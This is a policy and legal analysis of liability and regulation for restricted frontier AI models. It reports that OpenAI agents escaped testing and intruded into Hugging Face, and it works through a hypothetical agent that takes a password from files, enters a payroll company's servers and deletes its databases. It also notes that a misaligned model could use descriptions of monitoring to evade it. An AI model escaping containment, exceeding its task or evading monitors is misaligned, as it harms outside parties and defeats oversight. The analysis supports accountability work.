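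Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A report on a stolen key or an escaped agent may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and developers will probably be more candid if competitors can't read their reports. But the secrecy covers the existence of a report as well as its technical details. Outsiders can't obtain any report OpenAI made to California about the July intrusion, or easily find out whether it made one. They know about the intrusion because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to describe it.

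California will publish annual summaries from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028. Illinois's first is due by January 2029. The summaries must be anonymised and combine information from different incidents. This is harder with few reports, and there are likely to be few because only a few companies build frontier models and the definitions exclude most of what has gone wrong with them so far. If California received a single report in 2026, its office would have to describe that incident so vaguely that nobody could identify the developer.

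## Who is liable if a partner-only model causes harm?

An injured outsider would probably sue the partner first, because the partner chose the agent's task and permissions, but the developer may also be liable. No court seems to have decided a case about a partner-only model, so the answer comes mostly from general law on contracts, negligence and defective products. That law gives fairly good protection to people who are physically injured, but a company that loses money because someone else's agent took down its computers may recover much less.

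Liability takes three forms. Public authorities can seek penalties or court orders, as California's attorney general did against OpenAI in November 2026. The developer and the partner can bring claims against each other under their contract. Outsiders have no contract with either company, so they must rely on tort law, the rules on compensating people for harm. They can't claim the penalties in California's SB 53, which only the attorney general can seek.

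Suppose a California bank tells an agent running on Claude Mythos 5.2 to attack the bank's own payment software. The agent finds a password in the bank's files, uses it to enter a payroll company's servers and deletes the company's databases. Nobody is hurt. The payroll company spends $3 million restoring its systems and loses $5 million in profits. Its clients lose another $20 million because they can't pay their staff on time.

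### What the contract settles

The contracts for restricted models are mostly secret and may differ from the standard business terms. Under its standard 2025 commercial terms, Anthropic supplied its services "as is" and excluded warranties, so it didn't promise that a model's output would be accurate or safe to act on. The terms capped most liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's business terms had a similar cap.

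If the bank had paid Anthropic $400,000 over the year, it could normally recover at most that amount under such a cap, or 5% of the payroll company's $8 million loss. The first Glasswing partners used free credits, so a cap based on fees paid could be close to zero for them unless their contracts set a different one.

Both companies' terms also included indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues. Anthropic promised to defend customers against claims that their authorised use of its services infringed intellectual property. That wouldn't help the bank with a claim over deleted databases. In return, customers promised to cover claims arising from their own data or from prohibited uses. If the payroll company sued Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that the bank should pay, because the agent broke into a system the bank had no permission to test. The bank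 would reply that it never told the agent to do so. Indemnities often fall outside the cap, so if Anthropic won this argument, the bank could owe much more than $400,000.

A bank that uses the model through a cloud company may have its main contract with that company rather than with the developer, which adds another set of liability caps and exclusions.

None of these terms binds the payroll company, which can sue either company for its full loss. Courts also limit what the two sides can agree to. In California, for example, a cap can't protect a company that injures someone wilfully.

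### Was anyone negligent?

To win a negligence claim, the payroll company must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, broke that duty, and caused a loss that the law compensates. Most of the AI laws apply only once a model is released, but a developer can be negligent with a public model, a partner-only model or one that only its own staff use.

#### Duty

California law generally imposes a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. The bank very likely owed that duty when it let an agent with strong hacking skills work on files that contained a password to someone else's servers.

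The developer is less directly involved in the harm, since another company decided to run the agent. But courts often find that suppliers owe a duty when they can foresee the harm. Anthropic would struggle to call this harm unforeseeable, because Mythos 5 had already acted against real targets on the internet in the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July.

#### Breach

US judges sometimes decide whether a company was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by its size (*L*). Skipping the precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose limiting the agent's outside connections would have cost the bank $50,000 and prevented a 1% chance of an $8 million loss. The expected loss is $80,000, so the bank should have set the limits. If the chance had been 0.5%, the expected loss would have been $40,000, and the bank could reasonably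 have gone without the limits.

Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, so a jury would probably pay more attention to what the companies did. To get Red Team Access, the bank had to attest that it limited its machines' outside connections. If it hadn't limited them, that would be strong evidence against it. The payroll company could also argue that Anthropic should have checked, since Anthropic knew how its models behaved with internet access.

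Anthropic might reply that it was at least as careful as other developers. This would help but wouldn't settle the matter, because a court can find that a whole industry is careless. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, even though few tugboats had them.

#### Causation

The payroll company must show that limiting the agent's outside connections would have prevented the damage. Those limits might not have stopped the agent if it used a connection that the bank needed for ordinary payroll work. The evidence is in the agent's logs, which may not exist if the bank has an exemption from data retention.

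The developer could also blame the bank. US courts often let a supplier rely on an expert buyer to know about a product's dangers and guard against them. This defence is stronger for a partner-only model than for a public one, because the developer has checked that its customers are security experts. The defence works best if the developer told those customers what it knew about the model's dangers, so a frank system card could protect Anthropic in court.

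In California, neither the developer nor its partner can defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a state law in effect since January 2026, bars that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

#### Loss

Negligence law usually doesn't compensate pure economic loss, meaning money lost without an injury or damage to the claimant's own property. In 2019, the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak couldn't recover the income they lost when residents moved away. The payroll company's clients are in much the same position, so they would probably recover none of their $20 million from the bank or Anthropic.

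The payroll company's own claim depends partly on whether deleted data counts as damaged property, and courts have disagreed about that. If it does, the company could recover the cost of restoring the data and probably the resulting lost profits. Otherwise, most of the $8 million could count as purely economic loss. There is an exception for some special relationships, which the payroll company might use more easily against the bank, its business partner, than against Anthropic.

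If a jury found the bank 75% at fault and Anthropic 25%, the payroll company could still collect the whole $8 million from either one, because California makes defendants jointly responsible for economic damages. The bank and Anthropic would then have to divide the bill, and the indemnity in their contract could affect the split more than the jury's percentages.

#### Hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, also lets some victims sue, but it was written for people who break into computers on purpose. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under it when the intruder is an autonomous agent. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that what OpenAI's agents did in July would probably have been prohibited if a person had done it. The difficulty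 is that no individual directed the agents.

The payroll company would have the same problem, since the bank didn't intend the agent to enter its servers. The act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, so it offers little recourse against the developer. Mishcon de Reya points to a similar gap in the UK, where the hacking law dates from 1990 and releasing a harmful system negligently or recklessly may not be an offence.

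### Does withholding a model show care or foresight?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In court, the payroll company could cite that decision as evidence that Anthropic knew the danger, while Anthropic could use it to show that it had been careful.

Both could be right. What a developer foresaw mainly affects whether it had a duty, and its response to the danger affects whether it broke that duty. US courts usually don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to precautions that a company took after an accident, because that would discourage companies from taking them. The rule wouldn't exclude evidence that Anthropic restricted the model, since it did so before any harm.

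Restricting a model to vetted partners would be good evidence of the developer's care if a stranger had misused the model, but not if an AI agent run by a vetted bank had acted outside its assigned task. A developer accused of failing to prevent the agent's actions would need to show that it took other precautions, such as monitoring, warnings or limits on the agent's permissions.

A plaintiff could also argue that Anthropic already had a safer version, the public Fable 5.2, and chose not to give it to the bank. Anthropic could answer that those safeguards would have blocked the testing the bank needed to do. This is a good reason to leave out a filter that stops the model from writing exploits, but a poor reason to leave out any safeguard that would have kept the agent away from other companies' servers.

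Courts have a reason not to treat every restricted release as an admission that the model is dangerous. If they did, lawyers might advise a developer to release its next dangerous model to everyone and not disclose its concerns.

### Is an AI model a product?

Under strict product liability, the payroll company would have to show that the model was defective, for example in its design or warnings, and that the defect caused the damage. It would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Bystanders as well as buyers can sue under this law.

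But US courts haven't settled whether software is a product. An influential summary of the law, the American Law Institute's Restatement, defines a product as tangible property, though it leaves room for things that companies distribute in a similar way. A model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas in its output.

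Plaintiffs have since brought similar claims against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Florida sued OpenAI in June for strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, and also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

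The case most like the payroll example involves harm to someone other than the ChatGPT user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that the chatbot worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. She says OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account.

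If courts accept that argument, a warning about one user could oblige a developer to act. Monitoring would then be legally risky as well as useful, because any flag could count as such a warning. A developer that sends alerts only to the partner, as in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, knows less that a plaintiff could use against it. But a plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have wanted to see those alerts.

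These lawsuits concern a chatbot that the public uses. A court would probably be harder to persuade that a model is a product if only vetted organisations can use it, under individually approved terms. Even if the payroll company persuaded the court, it would again face the limit on purely economic loss, because strict liability covers injuries and damage to other property, while contract law governs most disappointed business expectations.

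### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product, and its explanatory passages include AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from that date.

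Mythos 5.2 came out in November, so if it was on the EU market by then, the 1985 directive will probably still apply to it. That directive is much less clear about software than the new rules, which would apply to a later model and might apply to a substantially modified version of Mythos 5.2.

#### Who can claim, and for what?

Only people can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim. They can claim for:

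- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they used it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that they didn't use for professional purposes.

The payroll company would therefore get nothing, even if the bank and all the servers were in Frankfurt. Its clients' lost income doesn't count either. If the agent had instead shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the patient's family could claim.

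A developer can't avoid the directive by supplying its model only to businesses. Liability depends on who was harmed and what they lost. The patient's family could claim even though the patient had never heard of the model, and no term in the developer's contract with the bank could limit that claim.

Some internal use may also be covered. Under the directive, a company puts a product into service when it first uses the product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. A developer that had never supplied its model to a customer could meet that definition if its staff ran a harmful agent in Dublin, but probably not if they used the model only in San Francisco.

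#### Who pays, and what must the victim prove?

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component. If a security company builds Mythos into a tool and sells it, the company makes the product and Anthropic makes a component, so a victim could sue both. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative may be liable too. A bank that only uses the model isn't a manufacturer, so victims would need to sue it for negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

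Victims have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the developer was careless. A hacking tool isn't defective merely because it can break into computers, any more than a knife is defective because it's sharp. The case for a defect is stronger if the tool attacks computers outside its task.

The directive also helps victims prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the victim has a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. These rules would matter a lot for a partner-only model because outside experts can't easily test it.

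The table applies the US and EU rules to the example and to some more serious versions of it.

| Loss | US negligence | US strict product liability | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company's deleted data | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Payroll company's lost profits | Usually only if they follow from property damage | Usually only if they follow from property damage | No |
| Clients' lost income | Usually no | No | No |
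| A person's deleted family photos | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| A patient's death | Yes, if carelessness caused it | Yes, if the model is a product and a defect caused it | Yes, if a defect caused it |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most important liability case so far concerns internal testing. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July intrusion into Hugging Face and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, and its title page doesn't cite SB 53 as the legal basis.

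One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure testing environments while breaking its own internal policies. The other law lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, a condition that threatens a whole community. In the complaint, the state calls OpenAI's testing a continuing danger to any computer connected to the internet and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

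The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

#### What the state wants

The state is asking for civil penalties, an injunction and abatement (an order to remove the danger). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title doesn't list them. Penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face wouldn't necessarily receive any money if the state won.

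The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could reach billions. An injunction requiring stronger containment or outside monitoring might matter more than either penalty.

#### How strong is the case?

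OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that the company takes misalignment seriously and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it is a weak legal defence. If every lab knew about the problem, it's harder to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable.

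The state alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them while it experiments. OpenAI has a good reason to do this, because it can't measure what a model can do if the safeguards keep stopping it. The state has a stronger case in its allegation that OpenAI tested such models in an environment it hadn't secured and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

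A similar argument could apply to partners, who also get models with fewer safeguards. The developer would have the same good reason for removing those safeguards, so the dispute would again be about whether it had provided enough other protections.

#### Other public and private cases

Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI over the same intrusion, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Four non-profits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their lawsuit, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. The non-profits want an injunction. Private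 plaintiffs can't get damages under this law, and must show that they have lost money or property themselves.

Hugging Face, the company with the clearest loss, initially tried to negotiate. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a complete record of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither. The record may be as valuable as the computing power, because without it a victim would struggle to prove what a careful developer could have prevented.

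### Insurance and government contracts

Anthropic or OpenAI could easily pay an $8 million claim, but a small security company with access to the same model might not be able to, and its insurance may not help much. Standard general liability policies in the US cover injuries and damage to tangible property, which doesn't include electronic data. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard generative AI exclusions drafted by Verisk, an insurance data company. Cyber insurance fits better, but many policies focus on attacks against the policyholder, so an insurer might dispute a claim over an attack by the policyholder's own agent.

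Even large developers may have less insurance than they need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. A partner should therefore check its insurance policy before giving an agent internet access, and a developer could make insurance a condition of access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists insurance among the published requirements for its trusted-access programme.

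A developer that supplies government agencies might try the government contractor defence. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a military helicopter, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. The defence could protect a developer that built a model to an agency's detailed design.

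The defence probably wouldn't cover the releases of June 2026, because officials approved customers but aren't known to have specified how the models should work. The approvals might still help a developer argue that it acted reasonably, especially if government testers had seen the same risks and raised no objection.

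## Which changes would close the gaps, and at what cost?

The most useful change would be to start a developer's safety duties when it begins using a model for its own important work. The duties would cover models that never leave the company, and they would already apply when partners got access. Requiring the developer only to notify a regulator would not delay defenders' access. Requiring the government to test the model first might have delayed partners' access to Claude Mythos Preview by six weeks or more.

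Congress hasn't passed any of the changes below. By early December it had three serious proposals for frontier AI laws to consider. Hashim and colleagues think the strongest is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

### Starting duties before release

A duty could begin when a model reaches a certain capability level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model very good at hacking would presumably need the same protections with 20 users as with 20 million, which makes sense if one stolen account could do great damage.

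The main objection to basing duties only on capability is that nobody knows how capable a model is until someone tests it, and the tests can be wrong. In *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation of how its proposals might work, a developer's own tests put its model just below a threshold for hacking ability. Government testers with better tools then find that the model crosses it. If duties depended only on capability, a developer that tested badly would face them later.

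It is easier to tell when internal use begins. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, also asked for models to be examined more before both kinds of deployment. Stix and colleagues recommended in 2025 that companies extend their safety policies to internal use. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on internal deployment and training among the gaps in regulation.

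A law of this kind needs to define internal deployment more clearly than California's, which leaves "extensively" undefined. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", which include AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. It doesn't matter how many staff use the model or whether customers have it too. For example, a model that ran training jobs for a small team would count, but one that summarised documents for a thousand employees wouldn't.

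Developers could object that reviews before internal use would slow their research. Americans for Responsible Innovation addresses this in its scenario by limiting how long the review can take. The developer notifies the government 45 days before internal use, and testers get 30 days, which can be extended only for good cause. The scenario doesn't require a government license for training.

That leaves some dangerous activity uncovered, since OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet during training in May and June. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*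 (2026) also says that risks now emerge during development, but the institute wants to develop best practice with companies and isn't seeking to impose requirements.

Combining the two triggers would probably work better than using either alone. Developers could notify a regulator about every frontier model they start using for privileged tasks, and the government could then test only those that might reach a high hazard level.

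### Disclosing more about internal models

Notification would help only if it contained useful information. California and New York already require summaries of internal-risk assessments, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for information on how developers use their models. But these rules give little guidance on the details. Charnock and colleagues try to supply them in four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | What outsiders could judge |
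|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How an internal model differs from public ones, its scores on AI research tests, its share of the computing used to run models internally | How dangerous the model might be, and how fast AI is taking over research |
| Usage | The model's tasks, how long it works without human direction, the share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews | How much damage an internal accident could do |
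| Safety mitigations | Monitoring methods, attempts to defeat them, results of misalignment tests | Whether the protections match the risks |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company bans, how it responds to worrying behaviour | Whether staff could misuse the model, and how ready the company is for an incident |

Disclosure in each category has risks. For example, a developer that disclosed it was moving a lot of computing power to internal research could reveal its strategy and push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish only broad or relative figures and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. They think developers can disclose some of this information safely, since Anthropic has already published its staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average.

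Details about usage could expose a company's methods or, if people rarely check the model's work, bring bad publicity. To reduce these risks, a public report could mention only "coding" or "generating training data". Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator could still find the underlying practices alarming. That is hardly a reason to withhold the information, since reporting is largely meant to reveal such practices.

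Information about safety mitigations is the most sensitive, because an attacker or a misaligned model could use a description of the monitoring to evade it. Anthropic has acknowledged that it relies on keeping such information secret. Charnock and colleagues treat training methods that shape a model's behaviour as mostly safe to publish, but would share details of the systems that catch violations through secure channels. Withholding those details from all outsiders would be a mistake, because METR's testing has exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

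Governance disclosures could make companies less willing to examine themselves, because they might have to publish what they found. Confidential reviews would reduce that problem, but then the public would have to trust the reviewers.

For companies that can't report everything, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four items:

- the worrying behaviours they monitor, and their planned responses
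- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- the safety mitigations in place
- the share of changes to frontier training systems that human experts review, and how they review them.

Developers would report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Reports could be short if little had changed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has a similar plan for AI research done by AI. It would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in building new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. In the group's scenario, a company files confidential quarterly figures, including the share of automated work that people review. Government examiners make their own estimates, and a large difference from the company's figures would show that something was wrong. The public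 sees only industry-wide totals.

The biggest weakness of any disclosure rule is that a developer can understate its risks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic while California has no routine inspections and only modest fines.

The four categories also don't cover partners' use directly. A similar list for partner-only releases could include the number of partners, the safeguards each group has switched off, who keeps the logs, and how many accounts the developer has suspended.

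### Checking what developers report

#### Independent audits

Brundage et al. (2026) argue for auditing frontier developers because outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the companies' safety and security claims are accurate. Two of the bills in Congress, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would also require approval before release.

Auditors may be lenient with companies that pay them and could hire them again. The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would therefore start with government examiners. Accredited private verifiers would help only once their market was strong enough to resist pressure from developers. Supporters of private audits could reply that governments can't hire enough specialists, and that rules like Illinois's ban on financial interests reduce the conflict. But yearly audits would come too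 late for most releases.

#### Safety cases

After Mythos Preview launched, Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended requiring safety cases before deployment, because developers would then have to give evidence for each claim and state their assumptions and remaining doubts.

Suppose Anthropic had written a safety case for giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. It might have argued that misuse was unlikely because only approved people could reach the model. To support that claim, it would have needed evidence about partners' logins and its own contractors' access. The unauthorised use in April would have disproved the claim, and Anthropic would then have had to fix the problem and revise its argument.

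Safety cases have worked in aviation and nuclear power, but those industries understand their machines much better than AI developers understand their models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models develop unexpected complexity at each new level of capability. A developer can also write a convincing safety case that omits a danger nobody considered. As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, one company's safety case can't stop similar capabilities from spreading through other developers' research.

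#### Resident government examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes resident federal examiners who would work inside AI companies, have full access to facilities and models, and review safeguards while developers build the models. The Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories, and the Federal Reserve does something similar at the largest banks. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

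Examiners who stay for years can notice changes that a visitor would miss. In the scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the lead examiner knows that a safety evaluation used to take six weeks and can ask why it now takes two.

They might also become too sympathetic to the company. To counter this, the scenario has a separate team from a national laboratory test the models. This team sees every developer's models and uses tests that the companies haven't seen.

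Finding enough people would be difficult. The scenario has 12 covered developers and puts 10 to 12 examiners at the newest of them. Teams of that size at all 12 would require 120 to 144 people, not counting the laboratory testers. The EU's whole AI Office had about that many people in April.

Resident examiners still seem the best check on internal use, because neither customers nor the public can see it. A safety case would give the examiners specific claims to test, and outside auditors could assess whether the examiners had become too close to the company. But examiners at the developer would learn much less about what a partner's agents were doing.

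### Giving partners duties of their own

Partners' duties mostly come from contracts, so the developer usually has to enforce them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, proposes that governments require developers, companies that host or supply models, and users to secure the systems they control. A bank, for example, might have to protect its API keys and limit its AI agents' internet access.

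A duty to report misuse would need separate rules. For example, they could require a partner to tell the developer and one public authority within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that someone had used the model without permission or to attack an outsider. A bank whose employee used the model to steal another company's medical records would then have to report the theft, even if the bank's own systems kept working.

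OpenAI has an interest in this proposal, since duties on users make it easier to blame users when something goes wrong. But a partner can control its employees and permissions in ways a developer cannot, so it is reasonable to give the partner some legal responsibility.

Safety duties for private partners could discourage small ones. Volunteers who maintain a code library can't run a compliance department, so they might turn down a model that would help them find flaws. Lawmakers could give them lighter duties if they used a version with more safeguards or a tool that returned only suggested patches. Larger partners would have less new work, because Anthropic already requires many of the same security measures for its higher access tiers.

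Developers also need to protect the access they give contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing launched, and calls for companies to commit jointly, in their safety policies, to stronger security. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a small government trial of more secure hosting to find out whether such hosting is practical and what it costs.

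None of these duties would compensate an outsider such as the payroll company whose databases a bank's agent deleted. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could give that company a much clearer claim.

### What would have changed for Mythos Preview?

The table applies the proposals to the first internal use of Mythos Preview on 24 February and the partner announcement on 7 April.

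| Change | Who would have known, and when | Delay for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a significant change in internal use | A regulator, around 24 February | None |
| 45 days' notice and government tests before internal use | Government testers, from 10 January if Anthropic had kept to its schedule | None to 45 days, or more if the tests found a problem |
| Resident examiners | The examiners, during training | None from their presence alone |
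| Yearly audit | An auditor, possibly many months later | None |
| Partner duty to report misuse | Anthropic and an authority, once somebody noticed the unauthorised use | None |

The February report would have given a regulator about six weeks' warning, but it might have contained little about hacking, because much of Anthropic's test evidence may not have existed on the first day of internal use. The 90-day deadline alone could have fallen after 7 April, so the definition of "significant change" would have mattered a lot.

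Prior testing is harder to schedule. If Anthropic hadn't had a version ready to test until 24 February, 45 days' notice would have delayed the start of internal use to 10 April and, with the rest of the schedule unchanged, the partner release to 22 May.

Testers in January or February would also have seen a weaker model than the one partners received, so the scenario requires another evaluation before external release. That evaluation could have taken place while staff were using the model. If it had started only afterwards and lasted 30 days, partners would have waited until 21 June.

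The harm from a delay like this depends on when attackers get similar models. The OpenBSD flaw had existed for 27 years, so another six weeks would have mattered only if an attacker had found it in that time. If every American developer faced the same tests, their competing models would be late too, but foreign developers wouldn't have to wait. IAPS put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so a 45-day delay would use up about a fifth of that lead.

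*Check Before Launch*, by the US think tank Third Way, would limit the harm to defenders by giving first access to those who protect critical infrastructure. It also recommends that decisions to block a model have time limits and be reversible where possible. Early access for a few defenders would shorten their wait, but they would be using the model before testers had finished. It would therefore suit closely supervised searches for flaws better than agents with internet access.

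### What the changes would cost

#### Compliance and duplicate rules

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the total cost. Charnock and colleagues expect the first report to be the most expensive, because the developer would have to list its internal models and set up a process. Later reports could reuse system cards and the summaries that California already requires. They didn't estimate the staff time. Resident examiners or government testing would cost far more than reporting.

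Smaller developers would find a fixed cost harder to bear. In the scenario, the rules apply only above thresholds for computing power and spending, and the company they cover spent more than $100 million on training in the previous year. Such thresholds spare most start-ups this cost, but they could also exempt a cheap specialised model that was very good at hacking.

Developers also face different rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork is costly and confusing and calls for one federal law that overrides state rules. The groups behind the September letter want a federal minimum that states can exceed. A shared reporting form would remove some of the duplication without settling that dispute.

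#### Leaks

If a regulator collected reports on every frontier model, attackers who obtained them could learn about unpatched flaws, weak monitoring or the location of model weights. Encryption and strict limits on access would reduce this risk, and regulators could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices without taking copies. They could still publish the number of incidents reported and the kinds of failure involved.

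#### The incentive to keep models internal

If a developer has to wait 45 days before giving a model to partners but can use it for research immediately, the rule gives it more reason to keep the model internal. The company would get the benefits without the delay or outside scrutiny, while defenders would get no access. Starting the review at internal use would remove much of this advantage, because the developer would already have done most of the review work by the time it considered a partner release.

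Developers would then have a reason to call early use "testing". The definition of privileged tasks would help address this, because a model that writes training code for its successor is doing real work even if its developer is also evaluating it.

#### The cost of waiting

Ziosi and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait for better evidence may expose society to serious harm. This is a good reason to require notification and incident reports first, because both produce evidence and are easy to change. It is a weaker reason to delay all government testing, since OpenAI's July intrusion has already shown what can go wrong during internal use.

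The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. That is more than twice as long as the period from the announcement of Mythos Preview to early December.
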